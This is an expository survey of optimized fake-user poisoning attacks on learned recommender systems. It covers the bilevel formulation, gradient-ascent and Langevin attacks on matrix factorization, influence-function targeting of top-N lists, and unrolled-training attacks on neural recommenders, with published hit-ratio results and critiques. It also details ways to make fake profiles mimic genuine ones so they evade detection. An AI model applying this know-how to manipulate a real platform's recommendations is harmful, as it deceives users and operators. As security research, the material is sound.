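# Optimized fake-user poisoning of learned recommender systems

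## Recommenders, fake users and the attacker's optimization problem

A recommender system chooses, from a catalogue too large to browse, the few films, products, songs or news stories that a person is likely to want. Many recommenders learn to do this from records of what their users have rated, bought or clicked. Anyone who can open an account can add to those records, and so can try to steer what the system recommends to other people. Security researchers call this data poisoning; an older name is shilling. Early studies used simple rules of thumb to fill the fake accounts. For about a decade, researchers have also studied attacks that choose the accounts' contents by optimizing against a model of the recommender.

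### How a recommender learns

*Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) divides recommenders into two kinds. Content filtering uses descriptions of the items, such as a film's genre and cast. Collaborative filtering uses only past behaviour, and infers what one person will like from what people with similar records liked. This saves the operator much labelling, but everything a collaborative filter holds about an item comes from the accounts that have interacted with it.

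A learned recommender is trained on the user-item matrix, a table with one row for each user and one column for each item. Most of its cells are empty. MovieLens-100K, a public film dataset used in attack experiments, has 943 users, 1,682 films and 100,000 ratings, so only about 6% of the cells contain a rating.

A filled cell may hold an explicit rating, such as a number of stars, or implicit feedback, a trace of behaviour such as a purchase, a view or a click. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky built a television recommender from viewing records. They point out that such data contain no negatives, since a person who never watched a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it. The data are also noisy, because people buy gifts and fall asleep with the television on. They therefore treated every cell as a yes or a no with a degree of confidence,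 which was low for an empty cell and higher the more the person had watched. Implicit feedback probably makes real users easier to imitate, since a fake account only has to click and doesn't need to invent a plausible opinion.

To predict the empty cells, a common type of model learns a short list of numbers, called an embedding or vector of latent factors, for every user and every item. Google's *Collaborative filtering*, a course page for developers, explains the idea with two numbers per film. The first runs from −1 for a children's film to +1 for a film for adults, and the second measures how far the film is a blockbuster rather than an arthouse film. For example, *Shrek* might be at (−0.9, 0.8), *Memento* at (0.9, −0.4), and a user who leans towards family films and hits at (−0.5, 0.6). The predicted score is the dot product of the user's and the film's embeddings, which is the product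 of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. For this user, *Shrek* gets 0.45 + 0.48 = 0.93 and *Memento* gets −0.45 − 0.24 = −0.69.

In a working system, nobody labels the axes. Koren and colleagues describe 20 to 100 factors, some of which have no meaning a person could name. Training adjusts all the numbers until the dot products are close to the known cells, and it penalizes large values to keep the model from memorizing the table. One training method alternates between finding the best position for each user with the items held fixed and finding the best position for each item with the users held fixed. Neural recommenders often keep the embeddings but replace the dot product with a network.

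Finally, the system builds a recommendation list for each user. It drops the items the user has already rated, sorts the rest by predicted score, and shows the top K, where K might be ten.

### What a fake user does

A fake user, or fake profile, is an account the attacker controls, together with the ratings, clicks or text it submits. The target item is the one the attacker wants the system to recommend more or less often. An account that interacted only with the target would give the model little information, so a fake user also rates some filler items, which determine where the model places that user.

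The two-number example shows why that placement matters. Suppose the target is an obscure film at (0.1, −0.4). The user at (−0.5, 0.6) has a score of −0.29 for it, so it ranks far down that user's list. Now the attacker registers accounts that watch the target along with *Shrek* and similar hits. Training places these accounts near (−0.5, 0.6), since their histories look like that user's, and shifts the target so that its dot product with them rises. If the target ends up at (−0.3, 0.4), the genuine user's score for it becomes 0.39, even though the attacker never accessed that user's account. How far the target moves in practice depends on the number of fake users and how much genuine data counteracts them.

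*Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) caps both the number of fake users and the number of filler items each may rate. It caps filler items because genuine users rate few items and a very active account looks suspicious. Together the two caps make up the attacker's profile budget, which varies widely between experiments. Huang and colleagues report results for fake users amounting to 5% of the user base, or about 47 accounts on MovieLens-100K. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020) uses 1%, or 131 accounts against the 13,100 users in a dataset from Gowalla, a service on which people checked in at venues. *IndirectAD* (2025) reports greater exposure for the target at budgets as low as 0.05%. Even a small percentage can mean many accounts on a large platform, and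 whether an attacker could run them is a separate question.

Attackers may want promotion (more recommendations for the target), demotion (fewer), or general degradation (worse recommendations for everybody). *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) links the first two to vendors promoting a product and the third to rival platforms. For a sense of the money at stake, Tang and colleagues cite a press report that one extra star raises a seller's revenue by 5 to 9%. That figure concerns the effect of stars on buyers, so it is only indirect evidence of the value of a place on a recommendation list.

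Most research on these attacks focuses on promotion. Huang and colleagues justify this focus by noting that an attacker can demote an item by promoting others above it. This is true, but the target leaves a list of ten only when ten other items outscore it, and promoting that many items may well be harder than promoting one.

The standard measure of a promotion attack's success is the hit ratio at K (HR@K), the share of genuine users whose top K recommendations include the target item. If the target appears on 3 of 200 genuine users' ten-item lists before the attack and on 24 afterwards, HR@10 rises from 1.5% to 12%. For comparison, a system that filled lists of ten at random from 1,682 films would put each film on about 0.6% of them. An unpopular target can start far below that, in which case even a fiftyfold increase may reach only a few people.

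### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the design and parameters of the victim model, the recommender under attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows neither, and usually trains a surrogate model, a recommender that stands in for the victim. The attacker fits the fake users to the surrogate and then submits them to the real service. The attack transfers if these fake users also succeed against the victim. Tang and colleagues object that the earlier optimized attacks they reviewed all used the same model as surrogate and victim. That setup doesn't test transfer, so its results are closer to an upper bound on the attack's success.

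Training a surrogate takes data, and papers differ on how much of it a "black-box" attacker may have. Tang and colleagues use the term even when the attacker holds some or all of the victim's training data. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems*, reserve it for attackers who can hardly get at the data either, and call the intermediate case grey-box. When a paper claims a black-box attack, it is therefore worth checking what data the attacker has. Some access is plausible because sites such as Amazon and Yelp publish their users' ratings, which a crawler can collect, but *Spattack* (2025) objects that access to complete interaction histories is often unrealistic.

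### Poisoning and tampering

Fake users alter the training data, which changes parameters that all users share. An attacker can therefore affect the recommendations shown to people whose accounts are secure. Papers often discuss poisoning alongside other ways to manipulate recommendations.

One type of attack, called profile pollution, tampers with a genuine user's history. *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders* (2022) lists malware, web injection and cross-site request forgery as ways to do this. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile web page makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site where the visitor is logged in, so that site records views or clicks the visitor never made. This changes the model's input for that person but not the model itself. Huang and colleagues report that earlier researchers found YouTube, Amazon and Google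 vulnerable to profile pollution, but consider it hard to do at scale because the attacker has to reach each user separately. Tang and colleagues exclude it from their study as an account security problem. Profile pollution can still overlap with poisoning, because a polluted history may be included in the next round of training.

The other way is to alter the content the recommender uses to describe an item. *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that add, delete or replace words in an item's text, and others that generate a doctored product image closely resembling the original. It classifies both as poisoning, which is correct when the recommender trains on the altered content. If an already trained model only uses that content when scoring the item, the attack doesn't change the model's parameters and is what Zhao and colleagues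 call evasion, an attack on a model already in service.

### Rules of thumb

The oldest way to fill in a fake profile is a heuristic attack, which follows a fixed rule without optimization. In the random attack, each fake user gives the target a high rating and picks its filler items at random. The version that Tang and colleagues trace to Lam and Riedl gives those fillers average ratings so that they look unremarkable. The bandwagon attack adds popular items so that the fake user shares favourites with many people and counts as similar to them. In the variant that Huang and colleagues use for comparison, a fake user with 30 filler items takes 3 from the most popular tenth of the catalogue and 27 at random from the remainder. These rules require little computation and little knowledge of the victim, but they don't adapt to the model under attack or check whether the target is rising in its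 recommendations. The profiles also resemble one another, sometimes closely enough to form clusters that a detector can pick out. An optimized attack justifies its extra computation only if it beats these baselines with the same number of fake profiles.

### The bilevel problem

The optimized attack starts from the outcome and works backwards. The attacker wants the fake data which, after the victim has trained on genuine and fake data together, leave the recommendations as close as possible to the attacker's wish. One optimization, the attacker's, therefore contains another, the victim's training. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem. In slightly simplified notation, the version in Tang and colleagues reads:

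$$\min_{\hat{X}} \; L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \big( L_{\text{train}}(X, \theta) + L_{\text{train}}(\hat{X}, \theta) \big)$$

Here X is the genuine users' data and X̂ is the fake users' data, which must stay within the profile budget. θ stands for the model's parameters, including the embeddings, and L_train is the ordinary training loss, which falls as predictions fit the data better. Training produces θ*, the parameters that best fit both sets. The attacker's loss, L_adv, depends only on the predictions θ* gives for genuine users. The formula separates the two datasets for clarity, but the operator sees one table and cannot tell which rows are fake. When the attacker works through a surrogate, θ stands for the surrogate's parameters.

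L_adv expresses the attacker's goal, so changing the goal requires changing only L_adv. For promotion, Tang and colleagues convert each genuine user's scores into probabilities across the whole catalogue, take the negative logarithm of the target's probability, and sum over users. The sum is small when the target scores above every other item for nearly all users. They do not minimize the negative of HR@K directly because the hit ratio changes in jumps. A small rise in the target's score has no effect on it until the target overtakes the last item on some user's list, so the hit ratio usually can't be used to tell which direction is an improvement.

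The problem is hard for two reasons. First, the choices are discrete, since a fake user either clicks an item or does not, and a star rating is a whole number. With yes-or-no data, there are 2^(fake users × items) possible values of X̂. Tang and colleagues' toy dataset, with 100 fake users and 300 items, gives 2^30,000 possibilities, a number of about nine thousand digits.

The second difficulty is that the attacker has to train a model on each candidate X̂ to learn what it achieves. In the toy example, testing all 30,000 possible one-cell changes to a draft would take three weeks at a minute per training run, and would improve the draft by only one cell. Huang and colleagues estimate that a gradual search could need thousands of iterations for each fake user, with retraining every time, and note that chance variation between training runs can hide the small effect of one adjustment.

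The attacker can search faster with gradients by letting clicks and ratings take fractional values during the search and rounding them at the end. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each cell, but computing it requires the derivative of θ* with respect to X̂. That means differentiating through an entire training run, which takes a lot of time and memory. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) describes a single-level approach that takes less computation because it treats the model's parameters as fixed while the attacker adjusts the fake data. However, this leaves out the retraining through which poisoning affects the model. Much of the difference between published attacks is in how they approximate that derivative or avoid needing it.

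## Fitting fake ratings to a matrix factorization model

Matrix factorization is suited to optimized attacks because the trained factors satisfy a simple set of equations, which an attacker can differentiate instead of the training run. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) worked out this approach in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* for a white-box attacker who also has all the genuine ratings. They defend that assumption with Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret.

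### The victim and the attacker's goals

With fake users in the data, and in slightly simplified notation, the victim's training objective combines the squared errors with the penalty on large values:

$$\min_{U,\tilde U,V}\; \sum_{\text{genuine}} (r_{ij}-u_i^\top v_j)^2+\sum_{\text{fake}}(\tilde r_{fj}-\tilde u_f^\top v_j)^2+\lambda\Big(\sum_i\|u_i\|^2+\sum_f\|\tilde u_f\|^2+\sum_j\|v_j\|^2\Big)$$

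Here u_i contains the factors of genuine user i, ũ_f those of fake user f, and v_j those of item j, while λ sets the size of the penalty. Fake users affect genuine users' predictions through the item factors, which all users share.

The attacker can add fake users numbering up to a fraction α of the genuine users, and each fake user can rate up to B items. Every rating must lie between −Λ and Λ. The scale is centred on zero, so a negative rating expresses dislike.

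Li and colleagues write the attacker's goal as a utility to maximize. In an availability attack, the attacker tries to degrade predictions in general, and the utility is the sum of squared differences between the predictions with and without the fake users, taken over all the items that each genuine user has not rated. In an integrity attack, the attacker tries to promote or demote particular items, and the utility is the weighted sum of their predicted ratings over all genuine users, with positive weights for promotion and negative weights for demotion. The utility of a hybrid attack is μ₁ times the availability utility plus μ₂ times the integrity utility. If μ₁ is negative, disturbing other predictions lowers the attacker's utility, so the best attack changes the target items' predicted ratings while changing other predictions little, which Li and colleagues call leaving a "light trace".

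### One item with one factor

Suppose the model has a single factor and holds the users fixed while it updates the items. The best value for an item is then

$$v=\frac{\sum u\,r}{\lambda+\sum u^2}$$

where the sums run over the users who rated it. Take λ = 1 and three genuine users with u = 1 who each rated the target 2. This gives v = 6/4 = 1.5, and the predicted rating for each of them is u × v = 1.5.

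A fake user with u = 1 who rates the target 5 raises v to 11/5 = 2.2. A fake user with u = −1 who gives the same rating lowers v to (6 − 5)/5 = 0.2. A high rating from someone with the opposite taste counts as evidence that the item suits that taste, so the attack backfires. At u = 0 the fake rating has no effect.

The filler items determine which of these happens, because the fake user's factor u comes from the same formula with u and v exchanged. Suppose the account gives a 2 to each of twenty filler items with v = 1 and a 5 to the target. Then u is about 2.0. If the twenty fillers have v = −1 instead, u is about −1.4, and the top rating for the target does harm.

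A fake user has less effect when the target has more genuine ratings. If thirty people rather than three had rated the target 2, the fake user with u = 1 would raise v only from 1.94 to 2.03.

Shams and Leith (2024), in *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, analysed the same update with ten factors. They generated four clusters of 250 users each, with tastes modelled on MovieLens-100K, and aimed 100 fake users at one cluster. They warn that random filler items may place a fake user in the wrong cluster, so they chose items that the target cluster rates consistently and much higher than the other clusters do. At least 90% of the fake users were then assigned to the target cluster.

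How far the target item moved depended on who had already rated it. When all its genuine ratings came from the targeted cluster, the factor that mattered most to that cluster shifted by 1.15 with 5 ratings and by 0.28 with 250. When the genuine ratings came from the other three clusters, the shift was 1.43 with 5 ratings from each and 1.34 with 250 from each. Having many genuine ratings therefore protects an item mainly among users who resemble those who rated it.

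The example with u = −1 is extreme, however. Shams and Leith found that real clusters rarely have opposite tastes and tend to agree on many factors. In their experiment with ratings from the targeted cluster, the target's predicted rating rose in the other clusters too.

### From the equations to a gradient

In the example, v rises by u/(λ + Σu²) = 1/5 when the fake user with u = 1 raises its rating of the target by one point. This is the derivative that the attacker needs.

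Li and colleagues obtain the general version from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the solution of an optimization problem. Here they amount to the requirement that no small change in any factor reduces the training loss. For item j this means

$$\lambda v_j=\sum_i (r_{ij}-u_i^\top v_j)\,u_i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v_j=A_j^{-1}\sum_i r_{ij}u_i,\qquad A_j=\lambda I+\sum_i u_iu_i^\top$$

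with sums over everyone, genuine or fake, who rated the item. Holding the users' factors fixed and differentiating with respect to one fake rating gives

$$\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial \tilde r_{fj}}=A_j^{-1}\tilde u_f$$

The matrix A_j plays the role of the denominator in the example. It grows with every user who rates the item, so each rating has less influence.

The chain rule then gives the change in utility for each point added to the fake rating. For an integrity attack on one item with weight w, this change is w(Σu_i)ᵀA_j⁻¹ũ_f, where the sum covers all genuine users. If the three people in the example are the only genuine users and w = 1, the utility rises by 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 per point.

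This gradient is approximate because Li and colleagues set the derivative of the genuine users' factors to zero, on the ground that those users' ratings don't change. In an actual retraining, changing the fake user's rating of a filler item changes the fake user's factors, which changes the target item's factors, and changes in the items' factors then change the genuine users' factors. Later work criticizes the gradient as incomplete for this reason. Shams and Leith expect genuine users' factors to change only modestly, since each user's factors depend on all the items that user has rated.

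With the gradient in hand, the attacker runs projected gradient ascent:

1. Give each fake user B items picked at random, with random ratings.
2. Train the factorization on the genuine and fake ratings together.
3. Compute the gradient of the utility with respect to each fake rating.
4. Move each fake rating a small step along its gradient.
5. Cut any rating that has left the range from −Λ to Λ back to the limit. This is the projection.
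6. Return to step 2, and stop once the ratings settle.

Retraining on each pass makes up for some of what the gradient omits, because the attack computes each new gradient from properly trained factors. But Li and colleagues keep the items drawn in step 1 fixed, because the limit of B items per user makes the set of permitted profiles very hard to search.

In the published reviews from NIPS (2016), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer suspected that the random choice severely weakens the attack. The one-factor example supports this suspicion, since the fillers determine where the fake user ends up. The same reviewer noted that the paper does not show that the procedure converges.

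Li and colleagues also derive a similar gradient for attacking nuclear norm minimization. This method completes the rating matrix directly and penalizes the sum of the matrix's singular values instead of fixing the number of factors in advance.

### Profiles that resemble genuine ones

Genuine viewers concentrate on popular films, so accounts that rate random films stand out. Li and colleagues therefore offer a second method, which treats the fake ratings as draws from a probability distribution:

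$$p(\tilde r)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\sum_{f,j}\frac{(\tilde r_{fj}-\xi_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}+\beta\cdot\text{utility}\Big)$$

Here ξ_j and σ_j² are the mean and variance of item j's ratings among genuine users. The first term makes a profile less probable the further its ratings lie from those means, and the second makes it more probable the more it advances the attacker's goal. Raising β makes the profiles more effective but also more conspicuous.

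The attacker can't sample from this distribution directly, because the utility depends on retraining the victim model. The attacker instead uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which updates the fake ratings in many small steps. Each step moves every fake rating towards the item's mean, moves it along the utility gradient in proportion to β, and adds random noise. The noise keeps the profiles varied, whereas plain gradient ascent would only increase the utility.

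During these steps every fake user has a value for every item. At the end the attacker keeps the B values furthest from zero for each fake user and clips them to the permitted range. This probably explains why the method also imitates which items people rate. The means include all users, so if empty cells count as zero, the value for a film that few people have rated starts near zero and is seldom kept.

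### Results on MovieLens

Li and colleagues used a MovieLens dataset with 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users, and shifted the ratings to a scale from −2 to 2. As a baseline they ran a uniform attack, in which fake users give random ratings to random items.

The availability attack's effect was measured as the root mean square difference between predictions before and after poisoning. Gradient ascent caused the largest difference, the Langevin method a slightly smaller one, and the uniform attack the smallest. Another test targeted a film with an average predicted rating of 0.8. An attack that only sought to demote the film lowered its average to around −0.3. When the attacker also tried to limit changes to other predictions, the average fell only to about −0.1.

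A paired t-test compared the items that fake and genuine users had rated, to check whether the fake profiles stood out. It flagged the gradient-ascent profiles (p below 0.05) but not the Langevin profiles at β = 0.6 (p about 0.7). The test covers only one aspect of a profile, and finding no difference doesn't establish that the two groups are alike.

One NIPS reviewer found the gains in the availability attack unconvincing. In the published curves, both optimized methods differ little from the uniform attack until fake profiles reach 10% or even 15%. Ten percent of 138,000 users would be 13,800 accounts. The reviewer also called the uniform attack a strawman, since anyone promoting a particular film would at least make the accounts rate it. This second objection is more serious for promotion attacks, because it leaves open how much of the targeted effect comes from the optimization.

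### Aiming at the recommendation list

Raising a target item's predicted rating doesn't increase the hit ratio until the target overtakes the last item on someone's recommendation list. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, therefore choose the fake users' ratings to get the target onto these lists. The earlier attack's integrity utility also singles out a target, but it rewards any rise in the target's predicted rating, whether or not the item reaches a list. Their description of the earlier attack as one on all the missing ratings at once is true only of its availability utility.

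Their loss compares the target t with every item i on each user's current list Γ_u:

$$L=\sum_{u\in S}\sum_{i\in\Gamma_u} g(\hat r_{ui}-\hat r_{ut})+\eta\|w\|_1,\qquad g(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x/b}}$$

The function g is close to 1 when the listed item outscores the target and close to 0 when the target scores higher. The double sum is therefore a smooth count of the listed items that outscore the target. The vector w contains the fake user's ratings, which may take fractional values during the search. The last term pushes most of these ratings towards zero. S is the set of genuine users whose lists the attacker tries to change.

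Fang and colleagues set b to 0.01, which makes g very steep. The loss hardly responds to a user whose listed items all beat the target by more than about a tenth of a point. The search therefore favours users for whom the target is already near the threshold.

The attack builds fake users one at a time, adding each to the data before starting the next. For each fake user, it minimizes L with the same kind of gradient that Li and colleagues derived, takes the n items with the largest values in w as fillers, and then discards the optimized values. The fake user gives the target the maximum rating and gives each filler a rating drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of that item's genuine ratings. The optimization therefore selects the items, whereas in gradient ascent it only adjusted the ratings of randomly chosen items.

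Optimizing one fake account at a time keeps each problem small, but the attacker cannot revise earlier accounts in light of later ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training*, make this objection to another attack that works the same way, and add that such a search can easily get stuck in a local optimum.

### Choosing influential users

Fang and colleagues found that the attack usually works better when S contains only some of the genuine users. They choose the users whose ratings most affect the predictions for the target.

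Measuring that effect exactly would mean deleting each rating in turn and retraining, which for their Yelp dataset comes to 504,713 training runs. An influence function estimates the result from a single trained model. The estimated change in user o's prediction for the target after the deletion of user k's rating of item j is

$$\Phi\approx\frac{1}{|E|}\,\nabla\hat r_{ot}^\top\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_{kj}$$

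where |E| is the number of ratings. Reading from the right, ∇ℓ_kj is the pull that the rating exerts on the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, so H⁻¹ converts the pull into a shift of the parameters, which is smaller where the other data hold them firmly. The first gradient converts the shift into a change in the prediction.

For the one-factor item, the estimated change has the right direction and about three quarters of the true size. With the users fixed, deleting one of the three genuine ratings lowers v from 1.5 to 4/3, or about 1.33. The second derivative of the item's loss is 2(λ + Σu²) = 8, and the deleted rating's own gradient is −2(2 − 1.5) = −1, so the estimated change is −1/8, which gives v = 1.375. The estimate should be better for an item with many ratings, since deleting one then changes v little.

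A user's influence is the sum of the absolute values of Φ over all of that user's ratings and all predictions for the target. The attack adds the most influential user to S, then the next, until S has 400 users. Fang and colleagues define a group's influence as the sum of its members' influences, so this greedy selection finds the best possible group by that measure. This is stronger than the guarantee they prove, which is at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible total. Experiments are needed to determine whether the same group is also the best one to attack.

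Fang and colleagues justify using only the influential users by analogy with model training, where dropping examples that contribute little can improve the result. The restriction may also help because these users are closely tied to the target through the ratings, so a fake profile can probably affect their recommendations more easily than those of people with unrelated tastes. A search over all users devotes part of each profile to people who still won't be recommended the target.

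### Hit ratios

The experiments used Amazon Digital Music, with 8,844 users, and Yelp, with 11,534. Each fake user rated the target and 20 fillers, the lists had ten places, and the attacker knew everything about the victim. For Yelp, Fang and colleagues report these values of HR@10, in percent, for different numbers of fake users as a share of genuine ones:

| Attack | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
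|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.2 | 16.2 | 41.6 | 49.2 | 64.4 |
| Langevin | 2.6 | 17.6 | 41.0 | 51.3 | 64.3 |
| List-based loss, all users | 6.2 | 23.0 | 43.2 | 53.2 | 68.1 |
| List-based loss, 400 random users | 2.6 | 16.5 | 41.7 | 49.2 | 65.3 |
| List-based loss, 400 influential users | 6.4 | 22.6 | 44.2 | 54.3 | 68.1 |

With 0.5% fake users, or about 58 accounts, the average target item appeared in the recommendation lists of about 2,600 people, up from about 17. The list-based loss helped most when there were few fake accounts. It nearly tripled the hit ratio of gradient ascent with 0.3% fake users, but added only about four percentage points with 5%.

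Selecting influential users contributed much less than the new loss. It beat the version with all users in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and attack size, mostly by about a point or less, and did slightly worse on Yelp at an attack size of 0.5%. These are averages over ten target items with no measure of spread, so the smaller differences may be chance. The choice of users clearly still matters, since using 400 random users removed nearly all of the advantage over gradient ascent.

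Fang and colleagues also tried keeping every genuine user and weighting each by influence. This took more computation and beat the 400-user version in nine of the ten combinations. The attacker therefore seems to benefit from focusing on some users more than others, and dropping the others is a way to do this with less computation.

The attack doesn't need complete knowledge. In another test, the attacker knew that the victim used matrix factorization but didn't know the number of factors. The attacker also saw only part of the ratings, starting with those closest to the target. The attack still beat the Langevin method, and it improved as the attacker saw more ratings. Guessing the wrong number of factors made little difference.

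The attacks weakened more when Fang and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled examples of each attack and deleted the accounts it flagged. On Yelp, at an attack size of 0.5%, the hit ratio of their own attack fell from 22.6% to 4.7%, and that of gradient ascent fell from 16.2% to 0.6%.

### What the optimization adds

The comparison omits the random, average and bandwagon attacks. The closest attack it includes is gradient ascent, whose fake users in this rerun all promote the target and rate random fillers. At 3%, gradient ascent already achieved nine tenths of the best hit ratio in the table.

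In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2019) compared an optimized attack with heuristic ones. They used a similar method but fitted the fake users to a neighbourhood recommender, which predicts a person's preferences from those of the most similar users. They then tested the fake profiles on a matrix factorization model trained to rank items. On FilmTrust, a small film dataset, the optimized attack with 2% fake users put the target item on 25.7% of twenty-item recommendation lists, against 0.8% for the average attack. The gap was much smaller on the denser MovieLens-100K, at 2.5% against 1.8%.

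Shams and Leith argue that a simple rule is enough to promote an item within one cluster. Without any optimization, their fake users give the target the top rating and copy the cluster's average ratings for well-chosen fillers. Predicted ratings shifted substantially in their tests, but those tests used 100 fake users for 1,000 genuine ones, a far larger share than the 0.5% at which Fang and colleagues' method stands out. Both positions can hold if careful optimization matters mainly to an attacker with few accounts.

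An optimized profile also depends more on the model the attacker fitted it to. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) fitted fake users to a weighted matrix factorization model on MovieLens-1M. The attack raised the hit ratio of five target items by 32% on that model, but by only 16% on another factorization model trained to rank pairs of items.

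## Fitting fake users to neural recommenders

Unlike matrix factorization, a neural recommender has no simple equation that an attacker can differentiate. Its parameters result from many small updates, so the attacker needs another way to find how they depend on a fake click. Tang and colleagues differentiate the training run itself. Huang and colleagues avoid the derivative by training a model that is already compromised and constructing the fake profiles from it.

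### Two routes from a fake click to the attacker's loss

In the notation of the bilevel problem, X̂ is the fake data, θ* the trained parameters and L_adv the attacker's loss. The chain rule splits the gradient into two terms:

$$\frac{dL_{\text{adv}}}{d\hat X}=\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \hat X}+\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta^*}\,\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \hat X}$$

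The first term is the direct effect of the fake data on genuine users' predictions, with the parameters held fixed. It matters for a neighbourhood recommender, which looks up similar users, including fake ones, whenever it makes a prediction. The second term is the indirect effect through training, where fake clicks change the parameters and therefore the predictions. Tang and colleagues argue that earlier optimized attacks left out this second term and so followed the wrong gradient.

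The criticism is too strong for the 2016 gradient-ascent attack on matrix factorization by Li and colleagues, whose derivation includes the second term and omits only the gradient through the genuine users' factors. In matrix factorization, a fake rating affects genuine users' predictions only through the trained factors, so the first term is zero and an attack without the second would have no gradient to follow.

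The one-factor example gives an idea of how much error comes from holding the genuine users' factors fixed. With those factors fixed at 1, one extra point on the fake rating raises each genuine user's prediction by 0.20. Suppose instead that the factors can change and that each of the three genuine users has also rated twenty other items with v = 1. If the target's factor is 1.5, the prediction then rises by about 0.19. The difference is small because the twenty other ratings keep each user's factor from changing much, and it would be larger for users with short histories. In a neural recommender, all predictions pass through the same layers, so the attacker can't ignore one group of parameters on the assumption that it barely changes.

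### Differentiating the training run

Gradient descent trains a model by repeating one update, in which α is the step size:

$$\theta_{l+1}=\theta_l-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_l,X,\hat X)$$

Each update is an ordinary formula in the previous parameters and the fake data. The attacker can write out all the updates as one long calculation and differentiate it from end to end, which is called unrolling. The derivative then follows its own recursion:

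$$\frac{d\theta_{l+1}}{d\hat X}=(I-\alpha H_l)\frac{d\theta_l}{d\hat X}-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}}{\partial\hat X}$$

Here H_l is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at step l. The last term is the effect of the fake data at this step, and the first term carries forward the effects from earlier steps.

For the one-factor item with three genuine users and one fake user, all at u = 1, and a step size of 0.05, the update is v_new = 0.5v + 0.1(6 + r̃), where r̃ is the fake rating. The derivative of v with respect to r̃ starts at 0, rises to 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175 over the first three updates, and approaches 0.2, the value that the linear equation gave directly. Unrolling doesn't require solving that equation, so it also works for a network.

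Computing such a derivative takes a lot of time and memory, because the software works backwards from the loss and needs the parameters from every step. Tang and colleagues put both time and memory on the order of L × m for L steps and m parameters. For example, a factorization model with 100 factors, 13,100 users and 14,000 items has about 2.7 million parameters, so storing them for 100 steps takes roughly a gigabyte, not counting intermediate results. The attacker also has to repeat the calculation after every change to the fake data.

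An attacker can reduce the computation by running the whole training but differentiating only its last few steps. In the one-factor example, the last step alone gives a derivative of 0.1, half the true value, and the last three give 0.175. With a single parameter this does little harm, because the shortened gradient still has the correct sign. With many parameters, the shortened calculation recovers a larger fraction of the derivative for some than for others, so the direction of the gradient changes too.

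Tang and colleagues measured how much the attack weakens with partial unrolling, using synthetic data with 900 genuine users, 100 fake users and 300 items. Unrolling every step gave an HR@10 of 0.568, while unrolling about 5% of the steps gave 0.368, or about 65% of the full hit ratio. The target item therefore reached the top-10 lists of about 330 genuine users instead of 510. One fake account for every nine genuine ones is far more than most attack budgets allow, so these figures are useful for comparing the two versions but are weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve on a real service.

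The other way is to choose a surrogate with fewer parameters than matrix factorization. Tang and colleagues also used an item autoencoder, a network that compresses the record of who interacted with an item into a short code and then reconstructs the record from it. The network computes this code from the record instead of storing a vector for each item. Because the record includes the fake users' clicks, the direct term of the chain rule is no longer zero for this surrogate, and the attacker has to compute both terms.

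### From surrogate to victim

In the same study, Tang and colleagues then used 131 fake users to promote five target items together in the Gowalla check-in data. They generated the fake users with one surrogate model and tested them on other models, including neural recommenders. The attack carried over to these models by amounts that depended on the pairing of surrogate and victim. Less popular targets reached fewer additional people, but their hit ratios rose by a larger multiple. Reporting only multiples therefore makes attacks on obscure items look the most powerful.

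Tang and colleagues also describe limits of the attack. It becomes weaker when the attacker has only part of the genuine data used to train the surrogate. The fake users also cluster in the learned embedding space, which gives a detector a pattern to look for.

Li, Di and Chen (2022), in *Revisiting Injective Attacks on Recommender Systems*, later reran the attack against three victims, with a weighted matrix factorization model as the surrogate. One victim was of the same type. The second used neural collaborative filtering (NCF), which replaces the dot product with a network, and the third was LightGCN, a model built on the graph of users and items. Fake users made up 1% of genuine ones, or 9 accounts on MovieLens-100K and 60 on MovieLens-1M. A hit meant that at least one of five target items appeared on a ten-item list. The hit ratios in percent were:

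| Dataset and attack | Factorization | NCF | LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, none | 9.01 | 10.94 | 9.77 |
| Random | 9.07 | 11.34 | 9.87 |
| Gradient ascent | 9.23 | 12.11 | 9.87 |
| Unrolled training | 10.17 | 12.29 | 10.08 |
| MovieLens-1M, none | 1.95 | 1.58 | 2.57 |
| Random | 1.96 | 1.74 | 2.64 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.06 | 2.01 | 2.76 |
| Unrolled training | 2.27 | 2.24 | 3.18 |

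Unrolled training beat gradient ascent in all six comparisons. Li, Di and Chen attribute this to the more exact gradient, but the two attacks also differ in how they choose filler items and in what they maximize. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from the more exact gradient.

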